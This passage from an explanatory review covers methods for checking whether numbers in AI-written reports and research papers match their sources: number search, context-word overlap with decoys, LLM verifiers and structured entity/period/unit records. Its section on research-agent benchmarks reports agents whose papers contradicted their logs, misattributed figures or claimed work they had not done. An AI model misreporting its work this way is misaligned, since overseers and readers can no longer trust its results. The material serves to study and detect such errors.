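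The benchmark supplied the correct evidence page. A model's own citation may point to the wrong one, so a real system would probably do less well. Even with the correct page, more than four in ten wrong answers passed. Tesseract Academy didn't separate invented figures from misattributed ones, so it's unclear how many of these were invented figures that happened to match a number on the page and how many were real figures from the page given the wrong meaning. Searching a single sentence instead of the whole page wouldn't help in the running example, because the 15% and the 8% are in the same sentence.

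### Correct claims that fail the search

The one-page search also rejected about 31% of the correct answers. Many correct figures don't appear in the source in the form the claim uses. For example, an exact search rejects the $500 million for 2024 revenue, which is calculated from the annual report's sentence, and the 1.08 in "Revenue was 1.08 times its 2024 level", which converts a percentage into a ratio.

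These cases are common in finance. In FinanceBench, 51 of the human-written reference answers were numbers that the program could compare, and 32 of those did not appear in the cited evidence at any scale because they were calculated measures, such as fixed asset turnover or an average over several years. For 15 of the 51, the benchmark's own two data files differed by a factor of exactly 100, because one gave a percentage such as 1.9% and the other gave 0.019.

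Accepting any figure that the program can calculate from numbers in the source lets through many wrong answers. Tesseract Academy tried this on the 638 answers whose figures were missing from the evidence page. The program found a calculation for 629 of them, and 45.8% of those 629 were wrong. The chance-match formula suggests that coincidence is the reason. A page with 69 numbers has 2,346 pairs, and adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing each pair (both ways round) gives more than 11,000 results, so almost any figure will be close to one of them.

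Even the annual report's single sentence contains enough numbers for this kind of mistake. The program would accept "Revenue was about $470 million in 2024" because dividing $540 million by 1.15 gives about $470 million. The arithmetic is right, but it applies the growth rate of users to revenue.

### Matching rules with a little context

Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, built allowances for rounding and arithmetic into a score for summaries, the Composite Hallucination Index. It combines separate scores for names, relations and quantities. The quantity score recognises four kinds of match:

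| Mode | Two figures match if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | they are equal after normalisation | "2,500" and "2.5K" |
| Tolerance | they differ by no more than 5% | 2,487,000 and "approximately 2.5 million" |
| Derived | arithmetic on source figures gives the claimed one | quarters of $1.2 billion and $1.3 billion, and a half-year of $2.5 billion |
| Temporal | they refer to the same date | "last Tuesday" and the date itself |

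A match in any one mode is enough. Taken literally, this rule lets 2024 match 2025, since the two differ by less than 5%. None of the modes converts units, such as milligrams per decilitre to millimoles per litre, which Katwe and colleagues leave for later work. They also note that the program can't check a figure in a summary when the source only says that something "doubled".

The program also records each figure's context anchor, which is the noun phrase the figure belongs to or the nearest named entity. The anchor is meant to distinguish an acquisition price of $4.2 billion from annual revenue of $4.2 billion. In the running example, the anchors for 15% would be "active users" in the source and "revenue" in the claim, and comparing them would expose the error. But the program uses anchors only to break ties, when a figure matches more than one number in the source. The annual report has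 only one 15%, so the program accepts the match without comparing anchors.

The score itself depends on a reference summary written by a person. Let *I* be the set of figures in the source, *R* the set in the reference summary and *G* the set in the generated one. Katwe and colleagues calculate five factors:

| Factor | Formula | What it is meant to capture |
|---|---|---|
| *f*<sub>1</sub> | 3\|*I*∩*R*∩*G*\| / (\|*I*\|+\|*R*\|+\|*G*\|) | figures in all three texts |
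| *f*<sub>2</sub> | 2\|*R*∩*G*\| / (\|*R*\|+\|*G*\|) | figures that the summary shares with the reference |
| *f*<sub>3</sub> | 2\|*I*∩*G*\| / (\|*I*\|+\|*G*\|) | source figures that the reference didn't select |
| *f*<sub>4</sub> | \|*G*−(*I*∪*R*)\| / \|*G*\| | figures in neither the source nor the reference |
| *f*<sub>5</sub> | (\|*R*\|−\|*I*∩*R*\|+\|*I*∩*R*∩*G*\|) / (\|*R*\|+\|*G*\|) | reference figures that the summary left out |

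> quantity score = (e<sup>*f*₁</sup> + e<sup>*f*₂</sup>) / (e<sup>*f*₁</sup> + e<sup>*f*₂</sup> + e<sup>*f*₃</sup> + e<sup>*f*₄</sup> + e<sup>*f*₅</sup>)

Suppose the reference summary of the annual report is "Revenue rose 8% in 2025". With exact matching, a generated summary with the same words scores 0.51, the false claim with 15% scores 0.43, and a version with an invented 12% scores 0.42. The false claim scores lower than the correct one only because the reference contains the right figure. A newly written report has no reference, so *R* is empty and the claims with 8% and 15% both score 0.35.

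The evidence that the quantity score works is weak. Across 16 summarisation systems, its rank correlation was 0.39 with people's average quality ratings but only 0.07 with their ratings for consistency with the source. Across 1,600 individual summaries, the correlation with consistency was 0.08. People had given 81.6% of those summaries full marks for consistency, which left little variation for any score to predict. One worked example also gives a faithful figure a score of 0.95, although the maximum under the published formula is about 0.64.

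An older program, HERMAN, relied much more on context. In *Reducing Quantity Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Zhao, Cohen and Webber (2020) trained its neural network to predict whether an article supported the quantities in a summary. They used one-sentence summaries of BBC articles as correct examples and made false ones by replacing a quantity with another of the same type from the same article, such as one date with another. A search of the article would find these misattributed numbers and so wouldn't flag them as errors.

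The network classified about 80% of its test summaries correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing. But fewer than 16% of the original summaries in the test set had quantities that also appeared in the article, partly because each summary was the article's own opening sentence, which had been removed from the dataset's copy of the article. Every replacement figure came from the article, so the network could have gained some of its accuracy by learning that a figure found in the article was probably wrong.

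Zhao and colleagues then used HERMAN to choose among several summaries of each article, and compared it with a program that chose the summary sharing the most quantities with the article. HERMAN scored higher by less than half a point out of 100 on the standard measures of word overlap with the reference summaries. In a small test, three volunteers compared HERMAN's choices with the summaries the models had ranked first. All three agreed on 19 pairs, and preferred HERMAN's choice in 12 of those.

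One of those 12 shows that people can make the same mistake as a number search. According to the article, a tax on insurance would increase from 6% to 9.5%. One summary said premiums would increase "by 9%" and the other "by 9.5%". All three volunteers chose the second as more faithful, although 9.5% was the new tax rate, not the increase in premiums.

### Nomad's numeric grounding score

Jia and colleagues used number matching to score whole reports. They divided each report into sentences, table rows and list items, and searched for every figure in five places, starting with the sources cited beside it. The figure's mark depends on where the program first finds it and on whether its sentence, row or item has a citation:

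| Where the program finds the figure | With a citation beside it | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| In a source cited in the same sentence, row or item | 1.0 | – |
| In a source cited elsewhere in the section | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| In a source cited elsewhere in the report | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Only in the text of an earlier section | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only in the record of Nomad's own search | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Nowhere | 0 | 0 |
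| Nowhere, because the program can't open the cited sources | 0.1 | – |

A section's score is the average mark of its figures. The report's score is the average mark of all its figures, so sections with more figures count for more. The results below show the report's score multiplied by 100.

The tags that score 0.4 and 0.2 are called "misattributed", which here means that the citation is misplaced. A figure with one of these tags may still describe exactly what the sentence says it does. The false revenue claim, which cites the annual report, gets the full 1.0. The correct claim that revenue was about $500 million in 2024 gets 0 for its 500 if that number appears nowhere else in the cited sources, the report or the search record.

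Some of the weights have odd effects. If a figure occurs in a source cited elsewhere in the section, deleting the wrong citation beside it raises its mark from 0.4 to 0.8. An invented figure gets 0 the first time, but its repetition in a later section gets 0.5. Jia and colleagues included this rule so that a report wouldn't lose marks for repeating a figure without citing it again. The wider searches also cover far more numbers, which makes chance matches more likely.

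### The separate factuality score

Because number matching can't detect a wrong meaning, Jia and colleagues added a second score. A language model first extracts every claim that contains a specific, checkable fact, such as a number, date, name or event. An LLM judge, a general language model prompted to assess support, then compares each claim separately with each source it cites and rates it as fully supported, partially supported or not supported.

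The best rating counts, since one good source is enough to support a claim. The claim then gets one of five marks:

| Verdict | Mark |
|---|---|
| At least one source fully supports the claim | 1.0 |
| The best source partially supports it | 0.5 |
| The claim has no citation | 0.3 |
| The program can't retrieve any cited source | 0.25 |
| No retrieved source supports it | 0 |

The factuality score is the average over all claims. "Revenue rose 15% in 2025" should get 0, provided the judge identifies what the 15% refers to. Rating one source at a time can also penalise a correct claim. If a sentence compares the revenue of two companies and cites a report for each, neither report fully supports the comparison, so the claim may get only 0.5.

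### The results for three systems

Jia and colleagues compared Nomad with GPT Researcher, an open-source research tool, and o3-deep-research, a research system from OpenAI. Nomad and GPT Researcher both used OpenAI's o3 model for their main work. Each system wrote 35 reports in each of four settings. Two settings supplied documents, either reports from the United Nations and the World Health Organization (WHO) or 50 arXiv papers about AI agents. The other two gave only a research goal on the same subject and let the systems search the web. Each cell gives numeric grounding first and factuality second, both out of 100:

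| | GPT Researcher | o3-deep-research | Nomad |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN and WHO, documents supplied | 34.1 / 27.6 | 65.7 / 74.5 | 60.2 / 50.9 |
| arXiv, documents supplied | 45.3 / 36.1 | 64.7 / 82.4 | 65.9 / 45.5 |
| UN and WHO, web search | 42.4 / 47.8 | 67.6 / 72.9 | 65.8 / 59.5 |
| arXiv, web search | 33.5 / 40.0 | 78.0 / 79.4 | 67.5 / 68.2 |

With the arXiv papers supplied, Nomad and o3-deep-research score almost the same on numeric grounding, but o3-deep-research is 37 points ahead on factuality. Subtracting factuality from numeric grounding does not give the share of numbers that were misattributed, because the result is about 20% for Nomad (65.9 − 45.5) but about −18% for o3-deep-research, and a share cannot be negative.

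The two scores can't be subtracted because they count different things. Numeric grounding averages over figures, while factuality averages over claims, many of which may contain no number except a date. A report could copy every figure correctly and still lose factuality marks for getting names and events wrong.

Partial credit also makes it hard to tell why a score is low. A report with 100 claims gets a factuality score of 45 if 45 claims are supported and 55 are not. It also gets about 45 if 22 are supported and the other 78 have no citation, even though none of the claims has been shown to be wrong. This could matter for Nomad in particular, because its citation repair step leaves a claim uncited when it can't find a relevant source.

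Changing one part of Nomad can also change factuality while barely affecting numeric grounding. In the web search settings, Jia and colleagues replaced Llama 3.3 with OpenAI's o4-mini as the model that checks findings before the report is written. Numeric grounding changed by less than one point on both subjects, but factuality rose by about 8 points on the UN and WHO subject and fell by about 12 on AI agents. With 35 reports per setting, some of that could be chance.

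The numeric grounding scores are hard to reconcile with a simple count of grounded figures. By that count, 76% to 84% of Nomad's figures were grounded, compared with 22% to 33% for o3-deep-research and 11% to 21% for GPT Researcher. Jia and colleagues say the score differs from the count because it weights figures by where the evidence was found. But a grounded figure gets at most 1.0 and an ungrounded one at most 0.1, so a system with 33% of its figures grounded could score no more than about 40, yet o3-deep-research scored between 64.7 and 78.0. Perhaps the scores are averages over reports, in which case a few reports with many ungrounded figures would lower the count much more than the score.

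To estimate how often Nomad misattributes numbers, someone would have to check what each figure describes in the cited source where the program found it. Jia and colleagues' judge may have done this for some figures, but the published scores don't separate those verdicts from the rest.

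## Comparing the words around the number

In the annual report, 15% appears next to "active users", so a program that compared the words around the figure in the claim with those in the source might reject the false revenue claim. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built such a program and tested it on papers that AI agents had written about their own experiments. The agents' result files are public, so a person can look up what a number in the papers originally described.

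### The papers and the verdicts on them

The papers come from a benchmark in *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026). It tests research agents, which are language models that can run programs and search the web. Ten scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, proposed unpublished follow-ups to 15 of their own papers, in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics, and stated what a successful follow-up would have to show. Nine agents attempted all 15 problems, producing 135 submissions. For each problem, an agent received the original paper with its code and data, ran its own experiments and wrote a new paper. The instructions required every number in the new paper to trace to an entry in the agent's logs.

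GPT-6 Astra graded each submission four times, with access to its files, and the majority verdict counted. No submission met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check, which requires satisfying every criterion on a list. In 90 submissions the paper didn't match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the paper claimed work the agent had not done. Many submissions had several of these problems.

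When Alfaqeeh and colleagues went through the verdicts on individual criteria, they found many mismatches between the agents' papers and their actual work, but little sign that the agents had made up results. The agents failed the criterion for agreement between paper and code in 52% of verdicts, and the one for traceability of numbers in 38%. They failed the criteria for outright cheating, such as typing a result directly into the program, in about 1%. In typical failures, a paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, or ten repeat runs when the agent had done nine.

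Other research uses "fabrication" for both kinds of error. In *FABSCORE*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues had a coding agent check 6,978 claims in 144 AI-written papers against the accompanying code and logs. Their category "result fabrication" covers any reported result that differs from what the code produced. In 86% of the 206 such cases, the number conflicted with stored logs or files. The category would include both a figure copied from the wrong run and one that the system invented.

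The verdicts also depend on the judge. GPT-6 Astra, which graded the submissions, was also one of the nine agents and the most successful, with 11 of its 15 submissions passing the integrity check. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, grade 30 of the submissions by the same criteria. It passed 12, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6, and the two judges agreed on 22. Claude Opus 5.5 was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, but the sample is so small that this could be chance. Both judges found the fewest failures in papers by OpenAI's agents, so favouritism is probably not the only reason those papers did well with GPT-6 Astra.

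Alfaqeeh and colleagues attribute the disagreements to different judgements rather than noise, because each judge mostly gave the same ratings when it graded a submission again. But Claude Opus 5.5 graded only four of the 30 submissions more than once. In a larger test by Lee and colleagues, it graded 52 submissions four times each and gave the same integrity verdict every time for only 69% of them, compared with 87% for GPT-6 Astra. Some of the disagreement between the two judges is therefore probably noise.

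### What the unsupported numbers described

A failed criterion doesn't show where a wrong number came from. To find out, Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand.

| Label | Meaning | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | A result file gives this value for the quantity that the paper describes | 158 |
| Wrong source | The value occurs only for something else, such as another experiment, measure or run | 47 |
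| Not found | No entry in the files supports the value | 6 |
| Not a claim | The number is a setting, or the program extracted it by mistake | 45 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) appeared in the agent's files but described something else there. The sample contained too many of the numbers that the automatic checker accepts, so the researchers also calculated a weighted share, which was 81%. If they had labelled 10 of 50 similar numbers in a paper, for example, each of the 10 counted five times.

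The misattributed numbers fell into a few recurring patterns:

| What was wrong | In the paper | In the agent's files |
|---|---|---|
| Statistic | An error of 0.045 for the proposed method | The standard deviation (0.0453) from a different test |
| Model | A score of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The score of the baseline it was meant to improve on |
| Averaging | A mean error over three runs | The error of a single run |
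| Condition | An error of 0.144 for a control that used raw input | The error (0.1437) of a version with a trained encoder |
| Unrelated line | A 1.57-fold increase in the number of quantum operations | A line saying that one step took 1.57 seconds |
| Setting | A result of 0.1000 for an encoder | A value in the training configuration |

The match on 1.57 seconds looks like a coincidence. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026), which traces how agents use simulation output, warns that a number can match a line of output that reports a different quantity. Such matches are very common in the agents' files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested this by adding 7 to the last decimal place of 1,351 numbers to make them wrong. About 88% of the altered numbers still matched something in the files.

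This casts some doubt on the 81%. If a random wrong value usually occurs somewhere in the files, an invented number usually will too, and an annotator would then label it "wrong source" instead of "not found". The annotators traced only a few numbers to unrelated lines, and a baseline's score under the name of the proposed method looks like a real mix-up. Still, the label shows only that a number exists elsewhere in the files, not that the agent took it from there.

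Two members of the research team independently labelled 48 of the numbers. They chose the same label for 45, and for 47 they agreed on whether the number was traceable. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.89 for the four labels and 0.96 for traceability. These values include four corrections that the first annotator made after a review found labels that broke the written rules. Without the corrections, kappa was 0.75 for the four labels and 0.83 for traceability.

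The first annotator also relabelled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the original labels, and chose the same label for 15. All five changes were towards "wrong source", so more of the numbers may be misattributed than the table shows.

### How the checker works

The checker is an ordinary program with no language model in it. It extracts every number in the paper that has a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent, provided it has at least two significant digits. It also records each number's context, which is the surrounding 160 characters in running text, or the row label, column heading and caption in a table.

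The program then lists the numbers in the agent's result files, each with a label. In a data file, the label is the names of the fields or columns leading to the value. In a log, it is the whole line containing the number. The label also includes the words in the file's path. The program ignores anything the agent wrote for people to read, such as notes or the paper itself, because a number in the agent's prose is not evidence that an experiment produced it. The program then applies three tests to each claim.

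The value has to match first. A claimed value *v* with *d* decimal places matches a value *u* from the files if *u* rounds to *v*:

> |*u* − *v*| ≤ ½ × 10<sup>−*d*</sup>

For percentages, the program also tries 100 × *u*, so 8.04% matches 0.0804. It ignores matches in bulk data, such as tables with more than 200 rows, because reported results rarely come directly from such data.

Next, the program measures how many words the claim's context has in common with the label of each matching entry. If *C* is the set of content words in the context and *E* the set in the label, the score is

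> *s* = |*C* ∩ *E*| / (√|*C* ∪ *E*| × √|*C*|)

Here |*C* ∩ *E*| is the number of words that occur in both sets, and |*C* ∪ *E*| is the number that occur in at least one. Identical sets score 1, and sets with no word in common score 0. If the context has ten words and the label consists of four of them, the score is 4 / 10 = 0.4. With the same label and a context of 40 words, it is 0.1. The program keeps the entry with the highest score if that score is at least 0.12.

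A high score can still arise by accident when a file has many similar numbers under similar labels. The last test therefore repeats the search with ten decoys, which are slightly different values in the same context. For a claimed 0.4583, the decoys are 0.4573, 0.4575 and so on up to 0.4593, without 0.4583 itself. The program then calculates

> *p* = (1 + number of decoys that score at least as high as the claim) / 11

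If no decoy scores as high as the claimed value, *p* is 1/11, or about 0.09, but one that scores as high or higher raises *p* to 2/11, or about 0.18. The strict version of the checker requires *p* to be at most 0.1, so the claimed value has to score higher than all ten decoys.

A claim that passes all three tests is "certified". If the value matches but the claim fails another test, it is "unattributed", and if nothing matches, it is "untraced". The researchers fixed the strict thresholds before they labelled any numbers. They made one correction later, after noticing that the program was treating rendered copies of the agents' papers as evidence.

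One paper in the study reports that half-chain entropy rises to 0.8749 bits. Two entries in the agent's files match this value. The better match is 0.87487, labeled `half_chain_entropy_bits`, and every word in that label appears in the paper's sentence. This match scores 0.38, higher than any decoy, so the program certifies the claim. The annotators also judged the claim traceable.

Another paper gives 0.1000 as the result for an encoder that works on raw sensor data. This value occurs 24 times in the agent's files, so a number search accepts it. The best match among them is the setting from the training configuration, which scores 0.11, just under the threshold of 0.12. The program therefore leaves the claim unattributed. The annotators labelled the claim "wrong source", so the checker was right, but one more word in common would probably have lifted the score above the threshold.

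### The checker and its alternatives

Across the 211 labelled numbers that were real claims, the strict checker certified 85. The annotators had found 78 of these traceable, a precision of 92% (with a 95% confidence interval of 84% to 97%). Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared the checker with a number search and two other methods:

- Sentence embeddings replace the word-overlap score. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists.
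- An LLM verifier, here Claude Opus 5.5, reads the labelling guide, the claim's context and the three best-matching entries, then chooses one of the four labels.

The comparison covered 129 claims that had not been used to tune any of the methods. Of these, 94 were traceable and 35 were not. Specificity can be calculated from the published counts.

| Method | Accepted | Traceable among these | Precision | Recall | Specificity |
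|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number search | 127 | 94 | 74% | 100% | 6% |
| Embeddings | 21 | 20 | 95% | 21% | 97% |
| Embeddings with decoys | 54 | 40 | 74% | 43% | 60% |
| Strict checker | 57 | 51 | 89% | 54% | 83% |
| LLM verifier | 102 | 91 | 89% | 97% | 69% |
| Checker and LLM verifier agree | 52 | 51 | 98% | 54% | 97% |

The number search rejected almost no claims, so its precision is close to the 73% that accepting every claim would give. The checker found 54% of the traceable claims in the sample, but this overstates its recall because certified claims make up a larger share of the sample than of the papers. Weighting the sample to correct for this lowers recall to about a third.

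Sentence embeddings did worse than plain word overlap. The researchers set the embedding threshold to match the checker's precision on the tuning data, and at that setting it accepted only 21 claims. Embeddings are good at recognising paraphrases, but this task depends on exact words. Labels in result files often look like `rel_l2_std`, where only the last three letters show that the number is a standard deviation and not a mean.

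Nearly all of the checker's benefit against misattributed numbers comes from word overlap. Without the decoy test, the checker accepted 103 of the 211 claims, 8 of them wrongly. Adding the test reduced the wrong acceptances only from 8 to 7 and also removed 17 correct ones. The test is much more useful against invented numbers, where it cut the checker's acceptance rate for deliberately altered values from 18.9% to 1.3%.

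The LLM verifier has the opposite weakness from the checker. It recognised nearly all the traceable claims, but across the whole sample it accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed numbers, or 40%. It accepted none of the six numbers that the annotators couldn't find. The study doesn't analyse the 19 mistakes. The model may have accepted numbers whose labels were nearly right, such as the error of another version of the same method.

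The result applies to one model with one prompt. The model was given only the three entries that the checker's search ranked highest, whereas the annotators could open other files. If the right entry was not among the three, the model could not find it.

Because the checker and the LLM verifier make different mistakes, they work well together. The published counts for the 129 claims can be split by the two verdicts:

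| | LLM verifier accepts | LLM verifier rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Checker certifies** | 51 of 52 traceable | 0 of 5 traceable |
| **Checker doesn't certify** | 40 of 50 traceable | 3 of 22 traceable |

The LLM verifier rejected five of the six claims that the checker had wrongly certified. Of the 52 claims that both accepted, one was wrong. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest letting the checker certify what it can and using the LLM to sort the rest for human review. The five claims in the top right cell are a reason to run the LLM on the certified claims too, although five is too few to be sure.

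### Why an uncertified claim may still be right

The annotators found that 80 of the 126 real claims the strict checker did not certify were traceable, so treating all 126 as errors would have been wrong in nearly two thirds of cases.

The researchers looked into 37 of the traceable claims that the checker had missed:

- For 13, it found the right entry and no decoy scored as high, but the overlap fell just short of 0.12. These sentences typically reported several numbers, and every additional word in the context lowers the score.
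- For 6, the decoys scored as high as the real value. This happens in large grids of results, where neighbouring values have almost the same labels.
- For 18, a different entry scored highest, often a line in a log or an entry with a vague label.

In all three cases, the cause is the wording of the sentence or the way the agent stored its results, neither of which makes the number wrong. Looser thresholds raised recall on the held-out papers from 34% to between 51% and 55%, but they lowered precision from 95% to just under 90%, and the checker accepted three to seven times as many altered values.

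The same problem affects comparisons between agents. The researchers ran the strict checker on 99 submissions with 14,577 claims, excluding many of the largest submissions because they took too long or needed too much storage. On average, it certified 76% of the claims in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in those of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, but only 8% to 17% for each of the other seven agents. Alfaqeeh and colleagues attribute the gap to how traceable the agents' numbers are, because among the labelled claims, the checker found about half of the traceable ones both for GPT-5.6 Sol and for the other agents combined.

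That explanation doesn't fit well with the percentages. A checker that finds only half of an agent's traceable claims, and is right about 90% of the time, cannot certify 76% of all the agent's claims. Even if every number in GPT-6 Astra's papers were traceable, the checker would have to find 76% of them. So at least part of the gap must come from how easily the checker can match these agents' papers to their files, perhaps because the files have clearer labels.

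GPT-6 Astra gave Claude Opus 5.5's papers high marks for integrity, and 99% of the values in them occur somewhere in the agent's result files, yet the checker certified only 14%. The researchers leave this discrepancy unexplained. GPT-6 Astra had only two or three criteria on traceability per submission, so it may have checked the headline numbers and missed problems elsewhere. When the researchers read 14 of the uncertified claims, they found some traceable numbers in crowded sentences and others that the agent had calculated while writing and never saved.

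An agent can avoid much of this searching by recording the source of each number as it writes, as ScientistOne does with its tags. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in which agents kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to output files. When other agents recomputed headline findings from the saved files, they reproduced every claim they tested. But a journal the agents ran found exaggerated claims in about three quarters of its submissions.

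### When one sentence holds two facts

The checker depends on each number in the files having its own label. The annual report has no such labels, only a sentence with two growth rates:

> Active users rose 15% to 2.3 million in 2025, while revenue rose 8% to $540 million.

Suppose the program treats this sentence as one entry, as it would a line in a log. If the year counts as a word and the other figures don't, its content words are "active", "users", "rose", "million", "2025" and "revenue". Every content word in the claims below also occurs in the sentence.

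| Claim | Supported? | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Active users rose 15% in 2025." | Yes | 4 / (√6 × √4) | 0.82 |
| "Revenue rose 15% in 2025." | No | 3 / (√6 × √3) | 0.71 |
| "Revenue rose 8% in 2025." | Yes | 3 / (√6 × √3) | 0.71 |

The false claim scores almost six times the threshold, the same as the correct claim about revenue, because the two differ only in the figure. The decoys for 15% are the other odd percentages from 5% to 25%, and none of them occurs in the sentence. The program would therefore certify the false claim, but it wouldn't evaluate the correct one, because 8% has only one significant digit.

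The result changes if the company stores the two figures separately, as `active_users_growth` = 15 and `revenue_growth` = 8. The only entry that matches 15% now has the words "active", "users" and "growth" in its label. The correct claim about users scores 2 / (√5 × √4) = 0.45, and the false claim about revenue scores 0.

Even separate labels don't always help with claims this short. If the label also included the year, the false claim would share "2025" with it and score 1 / (√6 × √3) = 0.24, enough to pass. The year would matter less in a longer context. With 20 content words around the number, one word shared with the same four-word label gives a score of only 0.05.

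For the original sentence, no threshold on the overlap score can accept the correct revenue claim and reject the false one. The program finds both "revenue" and 15% in the sentence, but the score doesn't account for word order or grammar, which connect the 15% to users.

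## Checking entity, measure, period, unit and scope separately

In the Point72 case, GPT-6 Astra gave one firm's 256 Take-Two shares as the group's holding, instead of the 2,854,645 that three firms reported between them. Number matching accepts the answer. Comparing words might not catch the error either, since the row and the answer are both about Take-Two shares. A record with a separate field for each part of the figure's meaning shows where the two differ:

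| Field | The answer | The figure in the filing |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 256 | 256 |
| Entity | the Point72 group | one firm in the group |
| Measure | Take-Two shares held | Take-Two shares held |
| Period | end of 2022 | end of 2022 |
| Unit | shares | shares |
| Scope | every reporting firm in the group | that firm's own report |

### Comparing two records

A program that works this way turns the claim into a record, finds the same value in the source, builds a record for the figure there, and compares the two field by field. The claim passes if every field agrees. Otherwise, the program rejects it and names the field that differs.

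The annual report's sentence, "Active users rose 15% to 2.3 million in 2025, while revenue rose 8% to $540 million", produces four records. In all four, the entity is the company and the scope is the whole business.

| Value | Measure | Period | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | growth in active users | 2025 | per cent |
| 2.3 million | active users | 2025 | users |
| 8 | growth in revenue | 2025 | per cent |
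| 540 million | revenue | 2025 | dollars |

The false claim, "Revenue rose 15% in 2025", has the value 15, so the program compares it with the first record. The claim matches that record on entity, period, unit and scope but fails on measure, because the claim is about revenue growth and the record is about user growth. The word-overlap score accepted the claim because "revenue" occurs in the source sentence, but the program assigns that word to a different record.

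Other claims have errors in other fields. "Active users rose 15% in 2024" has the wrong period, "Revenue was $540 thousand in 2025" has the wrong unit, and "European revenue was $540 million in 2025" has the wrong scope.

Comparing the records is simple, but filling them in is hard because a person or program has to decide that 15% goes with users and 8% with revenue. A model that fills in the records can make the same mistake as the model that wrote the claim. If it records the source's 15% as revenue growth, the two records agree and the false claim passes.

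### Records that companies supply

Company accounts often record most of these details separately using XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language), a standard for attaching machine-readable labels to figures in business reports. XBRL International's *XBRL Essentials* gives the example of Acme Inc., which made a profit of $10 million in 2013. The file stores the value with a concept (profit), a unit (dollars), a period (2013) and an entity (Acme Inc.), and this record is called a fact. The concepts come from a published list, or taxonomy, such as the one for US accounting rules. A report can add other labels, such as a region, to specify the figure's scope.

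According to *Inline XBRL*, a guide from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, US companies must tag the cover page and financial statements, including footnotes, in their annual and quarterly reports. They must also tag some information in the proxy statements they send to shareholders before a vote. The guide's list of required items doesn't include management's discussion of the year, where figures such as active users usually appear.

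In the running example, the $540 million would therefore have a tag, but the 2.3 million users and their 15% growth probably wouldn't. The 8% revenue growth might not have one either, although a program could calculate it from the tagged revenue for 2024 and 2025. XBRL would be enough to show that revenue did not rise 15%, but not that the 15% describes users.

Tags can also be missing or inconsistent. XBRL lets companies add their own concepts when the standard ones don't fit, and these are harder to compare. *FinVerBench* (2026), a test of how well language models verify financial statements, excluded 7 of its initial 50 companies because they used non-standard taxonomies, as many financial holding companies do, or lacked important items. Where a company had no tag for total liabilities, the study calculated the figure by subtracting equity from assets. Zhu and colleagues add that some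 tags are wrong or too broad, and that a missing tag doesn't prove that a company left the figure out of its report.

### Rules that aren't printed beside the figures

NumTrace, the test that includes the Point72 question, covers more than tagged accounts. It has 540 questions over 2,163 documents from the SEC's public database. Of these, 120 are about financial statements, 200 are about deferred pay that companies owe their executives, and 220 are about Form 13F, the quarterly holdings report. Investment managers must file this form if they control at least $100 million of certain securities, mainly US-listed shares.

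Form 13F has no XBRL tags, and readers have to look up some of the rules that determine what its figures mean. For example, the form switched from thousands of dollars to dollars. The SEC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Form 13F* (2026) specifies that the new form applies to everything filed from 3 January 2023, whatever quarter it covers, so a correction filed in 2023 to a report from early 2022 also uses dollars. A manager with an unchanged $150 million position would have reported 150,000 for September 2022 and 150,000,000 for December, because the December report was not due until February. An agent that assumes both figures use the same unit will report a thousandfold rise.

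Group totals depend on the "Other Managers" column, which shows which other managers share control of a position. It identifies them by numbers that refer to a list of names elsewhere in the filing. Managers below the $100 million threshold don't appear in the column because the filer adds their shares to its own. To total a group's holding, NumTrace takes the main filer's rows and adds a member's rows only when this column links them to the group.

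An amendment is either a restatement, which replaces the whole earlier report, or a list of new holdings, which contains only the missing rows. A program will count shares twice if it adds a restatement to the original report, and will lose nearly all the holdings if it replaces the original with a list of new ones.

In the pay questions, a deferred-pay balance likewise belongs to a particular executive, plan and year, because a company may run several plans and must report each separately. The plan documents also have several versions, and the reference answers use the one in force at the end of the financial year.

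### Three verdicts on each number

Zhu and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Each model wrote up to six search queries, and each query returned five passages. The model then quoted the lines it needed, chose a unit and a formula for each figure, and wrote a short report with citations. A program ran the searches and did the arithmetic.

Another program, the scorer, extracted the numbers from each report and gave every number three verdicts:

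- **Value** passes if the digits match those at the cited place, allowing for rounding. For a calculated number, the inputs must match and the arithmetic must be right.
- **Binding** passes if the entity, measure, period, unit and scope in the claim agree with those of the cited figure.
- **Support** passes if the cited source is an authoritative filing that no later one has replaced, and it backs both the number and its binding.

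The value check ignores factors of 1,000, so a wrong unit counts as a binding error. In one case, Claude read a column of JPMorgan's pay table as thousands of dollars and reported $542 as "$0.54 million". The digits match after rounding, so the claim passed the value check but failed on unit.

Some failures are much smaller. When asked how much of ExxonMobil's debt was due within a year, Claude and GPT-6 Astra both gave $4,892 million, which is the filing's figure for long-term debt due within the year. The total also includes $63 million of bank loans, so the right answer was $4,955 million.

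A claim that passes on value but fails on binding has what Zhu and colleagues call a "right number, wrong account" error, or a wrong-account error for short. Let *V* be 1 if a claim passes the value check and 0 if it fails, and let *B* be the same for binding. Over *N* scored claims, the rate is the mean of *V*(1 − *B*):

> wrong-account rate = (1/*N*) × Σ *V*<sub>*i*</sub>(1 − *B*<sub>*i*</sub>)

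The product is 1 only when *V* is 1 and *B* is 0. Suppose an agent writes five claims from the annual report:

| Claim | *V* | *B* | *V*(1 − *B*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Revenue rose 8% in 2025." | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "Active users rose 15% in 2025." | 1 | 1 | 0 |
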